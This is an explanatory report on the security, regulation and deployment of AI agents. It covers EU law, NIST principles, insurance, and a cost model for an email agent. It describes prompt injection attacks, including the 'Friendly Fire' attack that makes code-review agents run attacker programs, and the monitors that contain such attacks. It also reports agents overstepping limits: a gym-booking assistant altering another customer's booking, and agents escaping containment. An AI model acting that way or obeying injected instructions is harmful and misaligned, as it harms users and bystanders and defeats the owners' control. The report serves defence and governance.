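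Standards can describe good defaults for vendors to follow and buyers to ask for. In 2025, ETSI, a European standards organisation, published TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems throughout their life, including updates and disposal. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for agent applications in December 2025 and has since introduced a framework for rating how mature an organisation's agent security is. Following these documents is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

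NIST's work on agent identity is closer to the settings that matter here. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft plan released in February, drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, a separation that a reference monitor enforces.

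Owners can already apply much of this to a running agent, for example by replacing a shared account. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide with worked examples. Until it does, a buyer can ask for an agent with its own identity but has no simple way to test whether the vendor has implemented it well.

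The Frontier Model Forum's brief divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, outside services that agents interact with, and users. Each should secure the parts it controls. This division is sensible, but it leaves open who covers the losses when several of them fail together.

After the PocketOS deletion, the agent's maker, the hosting company and PocketOS itself could each point to another's mistake. The brief is right that potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants, but most users are less able than vendors to judge those permissions.

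### Using contracts to demand safer agents

A large customer can demand safe settings before any law requires them. For the recruiting agent, the contract might specify:

- a sandbox that is on when the agent arrives;
- a separate account for the agent, with no access to old applications;
- logs that the customer can export and the agent can't change;
- notice within a day if the vendor learns that an attacker has manipulated the agent.

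Governments are especially useful customers because they buy a lot and can publish their terms for others to copy. NIST's frameworks aren't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury says they often influence procurement standards and supervisors' expectations, especially in regulated sectors such as finance. Once NIST finishes its guide to agent identity, government buyers could require vendors to follow it without waiting for a new law.

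New procurement terms usually don't apply to agents already in use until their contracts come up for renewal. A vendor may also build a safer edition for the government and keep selling the old one to everyone else, so the terms help the wider market most when they require a change to the standard product.

Law can also make private customers impose terms on their suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of the technology they buy. Nannini and colleagues explain that a vendor whose agent assesses creditworthiness or handles claims may come under these rules through its customers' contracts. Unlike most of the newer rules, the Act covers systems that financial firms already use, though it isn't specific to agents.

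### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Nannini and colleagues consider it the EU product law that fits agents most naturally, because it covers standalone software. Whether the CRA covers an agent depends more on how people obtain it than on what it can do. The table applies the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, as described in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), to four kinds of agent.

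| How people get the agent | Likely position under the CRA |
|---|---|
| A company sells it as software to install | Covered, along with the maker's own online services that it needs to work |
| People use it through a website | Usually outside the CRA |
| An individual gives it away as open-source software | Outside the CRA |
| A company offers free and paid versions of an open-source agent | Full duties for the paid version, lighter ones for the free version |

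The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duties apply even to products sold years ago that the manufacturer no longer supports. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

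OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify the Australian agency after discovering the Medicare break-in, so the CRA's 24-hour deadline is a large improvement on what victims have experienced. But the CRA wouldn't have applied to an internal test that affected an Australian website. It also doesn't shorten the time before discovery, since the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem.

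The reporting duty also covers attacks better than agents' own mistakes. Forkast argues that regulators are collecting reports on software flaws but have no matching framework for how agents behave. If an agent makes a wrong payment without being attacked, nobody has exploited a vulnerability, so the manufacturer might have to report it as a severe incident, but only if it impaired the product's ability to protect data or introduced malicious code.

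From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to meet the main requirements, which aim to make products secure by design and by default. They will generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. Products already on the market are mostly exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, for example with an update that changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. Even then, the manufacturer doesn't have to bring the entire older product up to standard. Vendors update their agents often, so many agents will probably cross this threshold, but those that vendors no longer update won't.

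The most demanding part of the guidance concerns residual risk. A manufacturer can't base the acceptable level of risk on its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an agent that nobody can fully protect against prompt injection, this could mean removing a tool. But the guidance isn't legally binding, and it postpones the details of how the CRA and the AI Act overlap.

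It is too early to know whether the CRA will make agents safer, but awareness of it is poor. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the CRA, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells vulnerability scanners and so benefits from alarm about the CRA, but the survey came from OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research.

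### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its strictest duties, including cybersecurity, on "high-risk" systems. The classification depends on the field and on whose rights the agent affects. The recruiting agent is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An ordinary coding or customer service agent usually isn't high-risk and mainly has to meet transparency rules. A CV scorer that can only display a number therefore faces more duties than a coding agent that can read all of a company's secret keys.

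Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate. The Council of the European Union cites delays in the standards as part of the background to the change. The Commission had proposed tying the dates to the standards' completion, but the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates.

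The cybersecurity standard was still a working draft in early 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that an adequate standard must address an agent's privileges in the architecture around the model, because a rule inside the model can fail when the model does. They also argue that a provider can't meet the Act's requirements unless it can detect when a high-risk agent's behaviour has drifted from what the provider assessed. This test would rule out some agents people use today, but because of the postponement, no provider has to meet it before December 2027.

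An agent already in use by the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. The company with the recruiting agent wrote the script itself, so it is probably the provider as well as the user. If it redesigned the agent after the deadline, it would have to meet all the new duties, which it could avoid by leaving the agent as it is. This gives the company a reason to put off the kind of redesign that would protect applicants. The company could avoid this problem by redesigning the agent before the deadline, which would be a good idea anyway.

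Enforcement may be simpler for the largest vendors. When the same company develops both the model and the agent, the AI Office has exclusive power to enforce the Act, with some exceptions. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. But for most coding and browser agents, the Act contains few security duties for it to enforce.

### Audits, liability and insurance

Buyers could learn more from an outside audit than from a vendor's own claims. A state law may require an audit, or developers may agree to one, as in the voluntary federal accord of September 2026. But an auditor who examines a model developer learns little about the access a customer later gives an agent, so an audit would probably not have found the PocketOS key. Audits are most useful for checking what the developer controls, such as its default settings and how quickly it notifies victims.

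Civil liability makes somebody pay for harm after it has happened. If the company that owns the recruiting agent in the earlier example had to compensate applicants for the £10,000 of harm, restricting the agent would save it money. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals, mainly for injury and for damage to private property or data. A business that loses its database usually has to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may cap how much it can recover.

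A victim also has to show who was responsible, which is difficult when different companies supply the model, the harness and the tools. Good logs help, but they usually belong to the company the victim wants to sue. Outsiders may not even learn that an agent caused the harm, as the delays in Australia and Philadelphia showed.

Insurers could require safe settings as a condition of cover, as many cyber insurers did when they began to insist on a second login step after heavy losses from ransomware. To do the same for AI agents, insurers have to estimate how often claims will occur. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's risk can change faster than insurers can update their risk models, and link this to the broad exclusions that traditional insurers have introduced. Many customers also use the same few AI models, so one successful attack could lead to thousands of claims at once.

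An insurance exclusion leaves the owner with the whole loss, which encourages care only if the owner has read the policy. A small company without cover may also be unable to compensate victims. An owner should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers harm that an agent causes to others, even when no attacker is involved.

### How the rules compare with the pace of adoption

In McKinsey's surveys, the share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in mid-2026. The table's projections are based on continued growth of 13 percentage points a year. They only illustrate what a delay could mean, because two surveys are a weak basis for a forecast and the figure for smaller organisations didn't rise.

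| Date | What applies | Large companies scaling agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | | 40% (measured) |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 42% |
| 11 September 2026 | CRA reporting duties | 44% |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in fields such as recruitment | 60% |
| 11 December 2027 | Main CRA requirements | 60% |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 68% |

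On these assumptions, the share of companies scaling agents would grow from 42% to 60% during the EU's 16-month postponement of the duties for recruitment. About three in ten of the companies scaling agents in December 2027 would have started during the postponement. If adoption grew half as fast, about one in six would have.

Most of their agents wouldn't be high-risk, and some of those that are will lose the exemption when their designs change. But the postponement leaves people unprotected for 16 months, and it also enlarges the group of older systems that can stay outside the rules afterwards.

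### Should governments wait for better practice?

There is a good case against writing detailed rules now. A rule written in early 2025 might have required every agent to have a prompt injection detector. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks usually get past such detectors. Vendors would have had to keep a weak defence, and some customers would have mistaken compliance for security. Drafting is also slow. Nannini and colleagues report that OWASP's list of agent risks arrived too late for the drafters of the EU cybersecurity standard, whose working documents didn't yet reflect it.

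This argument is much weaker against rules based on older principles. Least privilege, separate accounts and protected logs have been good practice for decades and don't depend on how a particular model works. A law could require these practices and leave the choice of detectors to standards that are easier to revise. David Soto of Trellix similarly told IT Brew that governments should modify existing regulations to explain how they apply to agents. This would probably be quicker than writing a new law for each kind of agent.

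The history of home devices suggests that voluntary guidance can take too long to work. The Mirai malware spread through factory-set passwords in 2016, and Britain published a voluntary code against them in 2018. Too few manufacturers followed it, and a law banning shared default passwords took effect only in April 2024. ETSI's requirements for AI are based on a similar British code from January 2025. If a law followed that code at the same pace, it would take effect in 2030.

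Secure defaults can also spread without a law requiring them. Browser makers' warnings about unencrypted sites helped move most web traffic to encryption because a few companies controlled what nearly every visitor saw. The companies behind the most popular hosted agents have similar influence and could turn on safer defaults for millions of people. The threat of regulation might be enough to make them do it.

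Rules have the least reach over self-hosted agents, which need them most, partly because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) largely exempts software that people give away. Regulators can't do much about an abandoned copy on someone's laptop, but they may do better by working with the hosting companies and package registries that these agents depend on, which can warn owners or block dangerous versions for many users at once.

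## Deciding where to deploy, restrict or withdraw agents

Laws and better defaults will take years to reach many of the agents in use, so for now each owner has to decide what an agent may do and whether to run it at all. Security agencies, researchers and vendors mostly agree on how agents fail, but they disagree on how much evidence of safety an owner needs before granting access and how much is lost by waiting.

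### The case for low-risk tasks only

In guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre released in May 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all, because ordinary software may be safer and some low-value processes aren't worth keeping.

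One reason for this caution is that nobody can yet check an agent's security well. The agencies say that existing tests only partly resemble real use and can give different results after small changes in wording, which they think makes reliable validation nearly impossible. An owner who can't tell beforehand whether an agent is safe should use it where failures do little harm. This argument holds even if attacks rarely succeed today, and it also applies to harm that no attacker caused.

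Deciding which tasks are low-risk is difficult. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Centre's parent agency, discussed an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. Few people would have called the task risky, but the assistant could change a stranger's booking.

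A sensitive task can also be fairly safe. The CV scorer that only displays a number handles private data, but an attacker who fools it can't steal that data. What an agent can reach and change is therefore a better guide to risk than the subject of its work. The agencies similarly advise organisations to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

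It is also unclear how long the restriction should last. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* summarises the guidance as advising organisations to *begin* with low-risk uses, and the guidance itself recommends increasing autonomy gradually. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, still says to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks. The most consistent reading is that organisations should keep to low-risk tasks now and expand as evidence accumulates. The agencies set no threshold for that evidence, so cautious and ambitious owners could both claim to follow the advice.

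### Fast, smart or secure

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make a more general argument in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, an essay from October 2025. They claim that an agent can have only two of three qualities:

- A fast and smart agent can't verify its inputs.
- A smart and secure agent has to check everything slowly, because AI itself can't do the checking.
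- A secure and fast agent must have intentionally limited capabilities.

They argue that agents need to read untrusted sources to be useful, but that this access also lets attackers in. They add that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations".

If two copies of a model check each other's work, the same malicious text may fool both, so an unreliable model needs a different kind of check, such as a reference monitor. A reader objected in the comments that people are unreliable too, yet shops and hospitals work fairly well. This is a good objection, but it depends on the people or models in a system failing in different ways.

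A monitor of this kind weakens the trilemma because it checks the agent's actions instead of its inputs. Software can compare an email address with a list almost instantly, however cleverly an attacker has worded the injection. CaMeL, for instance, lost some speed and ability but kept much of both.

The trilemma applies better to work that CaMeL can't do, such as following a stranger's installation guide. Schneier and Raghavan's claim is therefore too strong for agents in general, but it describes the problem well for an assistant meant to do anything its user asks.

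### What "Friendly Fire" tested

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published "Friendly Fire", a proof-of-concept attack on agents that check other people's code for security problems. Vendors often advertise this use. Instructions hidden in the code could make the agent run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers tested four versions of Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. They also tested Codex with GPT-5.5, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. Both were standard installations, but running in an autonomous mode that lets the product approve its own commands.

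The AI Now Institute concludes that agents aren't fit for safety-critical or national security work, and advises against using them in cyber defence or critical infrastructure. It doesn't think developers can fix the problem in the model, or that hurried reviewers who see too many prompts will catch it. More broadly, it advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if people use its output to make security decisions.

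The attack in this one proof of concept worked on products from two developers, so it probably isn't an isolated bug. But the demonstration doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, and its tests predate Claude Opus 5, which did much better than earlier models in Anthropic's tests. It is therefore weak evidence for banning agents from uses where some risk is acceptable. For uses that need a guarantee of security, though, it is enough to show that the model and its built-in approvals don't provide one.

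The guarantee could still come from outside the model. Tests of two standard installations can't establish AI Now's claim that the mitigations in common use will all fail against the attack. If an owner ran the same code review in a disposable sandbox without secret keys or internet access, the attacker's program could damage only what was inside, as long as the sandbox held.

The attacker might still get the agent to report that the malicious code is safe, and an engineer might then install it. A sandbox can't ensure that the report is accurate, so AI Now's warning about security decisions applies even to a well-contained agent. A clean report shouldn't be the only reason to trust a piece of code.

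### The case for continuing to deploy

Supporters of deployment can point out that organisations already accept residual risk in other software. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* quotes CISA's acting director as saying that even a strong defence may not eliminate intrusions, which is why his agency builds its strategy on resilience. It would be inconsistent to require a guarantee of security from every agent when nobody requires one from email. It would be fairer to compare an agent with the person who would otherwise do the work, who also makes mistakes and falls for scams.

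The comparison with other software only goes so far, however, because no update removes prompt injection the way a patch removes an ordinary flaw.

Another argument is that the worst incidents involved avoidable mistakes. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes this as the main view among cybersecurity practitioners. The essay agrees that known methods would have prevented the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, but doesn't treat the problem as solved. It expresses cautious optimism that control methods can keep up with more capable agents if companies and governments invest enough in them.

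The United Arab Emirates is far less cautious than the Five Eyes agencies. Its government has announced that agents will run half of the public sector, according to Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026). Aleksandar Valjarevic, who heads the security company HelpAG, told the newspaper that agents shouldn't go rogue when organisations apply basic controls properly. HelpAG runs more than 20 agents in its own security centre and uses other agents to supervise them. But his argument depends heavily on organisations applying the controls properly, and even OpenAI failed to contain its agents.

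A company that doesn't deploy an agent loses whatever time the agent would have saved, and its employees may install their own agents, which nobody then restricts or monitors. This is a good reason to offer staff an approved agent, but it doesn't mean the agent needs broad permissions.

The agencies behind the restrictive guidance still support some adoption. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses, and said that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence.

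### Do defenders need agents of their own?

Attackers now use agents too. On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", in which language models automate stages of an attack on a network. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to many incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. The frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but they work faster and attack more organisations.

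Human decisions can be too slow to stop such attacks. John Harmon of Elastic, a company that sells security software, told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that deciding to take a live system offline can take an hour. If both figures are typical, the attacker has been using the credentials for 52 minutes before anyone decides. Some attacks leave more time. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reports that the FBI describes intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours.

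Harmon concludes that defenders must automate as well. He is right about the speed, but automation doesn't need a language model. A fixed rule can lock an account within seconds. CISA tells organisations to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outgoing traffic, and ordinary software can detect all of these. None of the measures that MeriTalk lists from the alert requires an agent.

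Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI and agents to become the best defence eventually, but says that such programmes need to mature and that basic security should come first (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*). Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes two vendors who disagree, each of whom sells products that suit his advice. One wants the government to fund defensive automation, and the other warns against adding AI to "a broken foundation".

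A language model is most useful for sorting alerts from many tools, which takes staff a lot of time. But security logs contain text that attackers can write, such as names typed into a login form, so an agent that reads the logs is exposed to prompt injection. Limiting the agent to a short list of reversible actions, such as disconnecting one laptop for an hour, would be safer. An attacker could still trick it into disconnecting the wrong laptop or ignoring a real alert, so fixed rules should keep running whatever the agent decides.

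Some organisations would find even that list hard to write. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gives the example of someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. An agent that reads text from outsiders shouldn't make that decision alone.

Roth's own answer is "defensive minimalism", or removing whatever people don't need. Every feature, long-lived credential and vendor connection should be removed unless there is a good reason to keep it, and some services should go entirely. The same test works for agents. Switching off an agent that nobody needs prevents every attack on it, with almost no loss.

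### An email agent in numbers

An owner can compare the options for a particular agent by estimating the expected loss from attacks under each. For example, a company might have 10,000 employees who each receive 50 messages a day from outside. It could deploy an agent that answers these messages by itself or one that only drafts replies for employees to send. The numbers here are assumptions, and an owner should replace them with their own.

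1. The agent reads 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 outside messages a day, or 182.5 million a year.
2. If one in 100,000 messages carries an attack, the agent faces 1,825 attacks a year.
3. If 1% of attacks succeed, about 18 succeed each year (18.25 on average).
4. If each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is $912,500 a year.

Suppose a successful attack on the drafting agent costs only $500, because an employee notices the strange draft and reports it. The expected loss falls to $9,125, even though the model is just as easy to fool.

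The agent that sends its own replies saves more time than the drafting agent, so the choice depends on the benefits as well as the losses. Suppose that, after paying for the software, the sending agent is worth $500 per employee a year and the drafting agent $300. The table shows the yearly benefit minus the expected loss, first with these assumptions and then with a hundred times as many attacks. The last row assumes a much better model, against which only 0.1% of attacks succeed.

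| Option | Benefit before attacks | Net benefit | Net benefit with 100 times the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent drafts replies | $3 million | $2.99 million | $2.09 million |
| Agent sends replies | $5 million | $4.09 million | −$86.25 million |
| Agent sends replies, better model | $5 million | $4.91 million | −$4.13 million |

At the original rate of attack, the company does best by letting the agent send replies. The drafting agent becomes the better choice once attacks are about 2.2 times as common. At 5.5 times, having no agent is better than using the sending agent with the original model. The drafting agent remains worthwhile until attacks are about 330 times as common. A hundredfold rise in attacks more than cancels out the large benefit of a tenfold improvement in the model.

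A hundredfold rise is a stress test, not a forecast, but it is plausible. If an attacker earns $5,000 from each success and 1% of malicious emails succeed, each email earns $50 on average and costs far less to send, so attackers have good reason to send more. Roth similarly argues that skilled network attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because their time was scarce, but that cheap computing power lets agents examine everyone closely.

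Attackers earn much less from an agent that can only write drafts, so they have less reason to target it. Using the same hundredfold rise for every option therefore favors the agent that sends replies.

### What the averages hide

The drafting agent's advantage depends on employees reading the drafts. With a hundred times as many attacks, it would produce 1,825 manipulated drafts a year. If employees sent 2.3% of them (about 42) without noticing the manipulation, and each cost the full $50,000, the losses would wipe out the agent's benefit. A company that chooses this option should test its staff with planted drafts and stop the drafts from loading outside images.

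Rare disasters also matter. Suppose one success in 1,000 costs $100 million instead of $50,000. This would happen about once in 55 years at the original rate of attack, so the company would probably have no warning. But it would triple the expected loss, to about $2.7 million a year. The problem is even worse for a company that a $100 million loss would bankrupt, because it can't average its losses over 55 years.

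Successful attacks may also come in clusters. The same average of 18 a year could mean none for five years and then about 90 in one week, when someone finds a message that works on every employee's agent. In that case, a limit on the total number of emails the agents can send would protect the company better than a slightly more robust model.

### Which uses need which standard

The three standards of security can be combined into a rule for deciding whether an agent should have a given power. The owner should answer the questions in order and count harm to outsiders as well as to the company.

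1. *Would it be unacceptable for this to happen even once?* If so, the action needs a guarantee, enforced by a rule outside the model. If nobody can write or enforce such a rule, the agent shouldn't have this power yet.
2. *Would someone notice the damage in time and be able to undo it?* If so, recoverability is enough, as long as the owner has practised the recovery.
3. *Would the benefit still exceed the expected loss if attacks became a hundred times as common?* If so, the use can bear the residual risk. If not, it should wait, or the owner should restrict the agent until the answer changes.

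| Use | Standard | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Editing documents that have saved versions | Recoverability | Deploy, with the old versions out of the agent's reach |
| Drafting replies to outside email | Residual risk | Deploy, and test whether people read the drafts |
| Paying suppliers | Guarantee | Deploy only with approved payees and a spending limit |
| Checking outside code for security flaws | Guarantee for the machine, residual risk for the report | Deploy in a sandbox, and don't rely on the report alone |
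| Labelling clinical trial results | Recoverability, if people can find the errors | Wait until someone independently checks samples |
| Choosing what to disconnect at a water utility | Guarantee | Wait |

In McKinsey's version of the clinical trial example, an agent labels a batch of results incorrectly, and other agents then use those results to analyse the drug's efficacy and report to regulators. Correcting the label is easy, but it only helps if someone finds the mistake before regulators approve an unsafe drug.

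This rule is looser than the Five Eyes advice in some cases and stricter in others. It allows an agent to do a sensitive task such as making payments if a monitor reliably limits where the money can go. Approved payees and a spending limit don't prevent every wrong payment, so the owner still has to tolerate or recover the small ones. But the rule wouldn't allow the gym assistant to edit other customers' bookings, although booking a class sounds harmless.

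The third question relies on guesses about attack rates and costs, and an owner who wants to deploy can easily pick guesses that favor deployment. One safeguard is to write down the assumptions beforehand and have someone who doesn't benefit from the agent review them. If reasonable changes to the assumptions reverse the answer, the owner should choose the more restricted option, since it's easier to add a permission later than to recover stolen data.

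### When to withdraw a running agent

A successful attack isn't always a reason to withdraw an agent. In the email example, the company expected about 18 a year and accepted them. But if it counted 30 in a year, it should suspect that its assumptions were wrong. If attacks were independent and the true average was 18.25 a year, the chance of seeing 30 or more would be less than 1%. The company could set 30 as a trigger before deployment, though its count would leave out attacks nobody noticed.

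Other events justify suspending the agent immediately:

- It takes an action that its rules should have blocked. The owner was wrong about its limits, so the decision to deploy it rested on a false assumption.
- Nobody can say what it has access to, or who is responsible for it.
- An attack that works against it becomes public before there is a fix, and the owner can't remove the permission that makes the attack harmful.
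- The person who is supposed to be able to stop it tries to do so and fails.

A company can withdraw an agent in stages, first stopping it from sending replies, then from reading outside messages, and switching it off only if that isn't enough. The Five Eyes agencies similarly advise organisations to roll back an agent's autonomy and access in response to failures. But if the agent has broken through its limits, the company should stop it completely, because it may break through the new ones too.

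The owner should decide in advance who can order a withdrawal. CISA similarly advises naming the people authorized to contain a cyberattack. After an incident, the teams that rely on the agent will have good reasons to keep it running, and the person responsible may hesitate to interrupt their work. A tested manual process makes the decision easier, because a company can switch off an email agent the same day if employees can still answer their own email. If nobody remembers how to do the agent's job, the company may have to leave a compromised agent running while it looks for a replacement.
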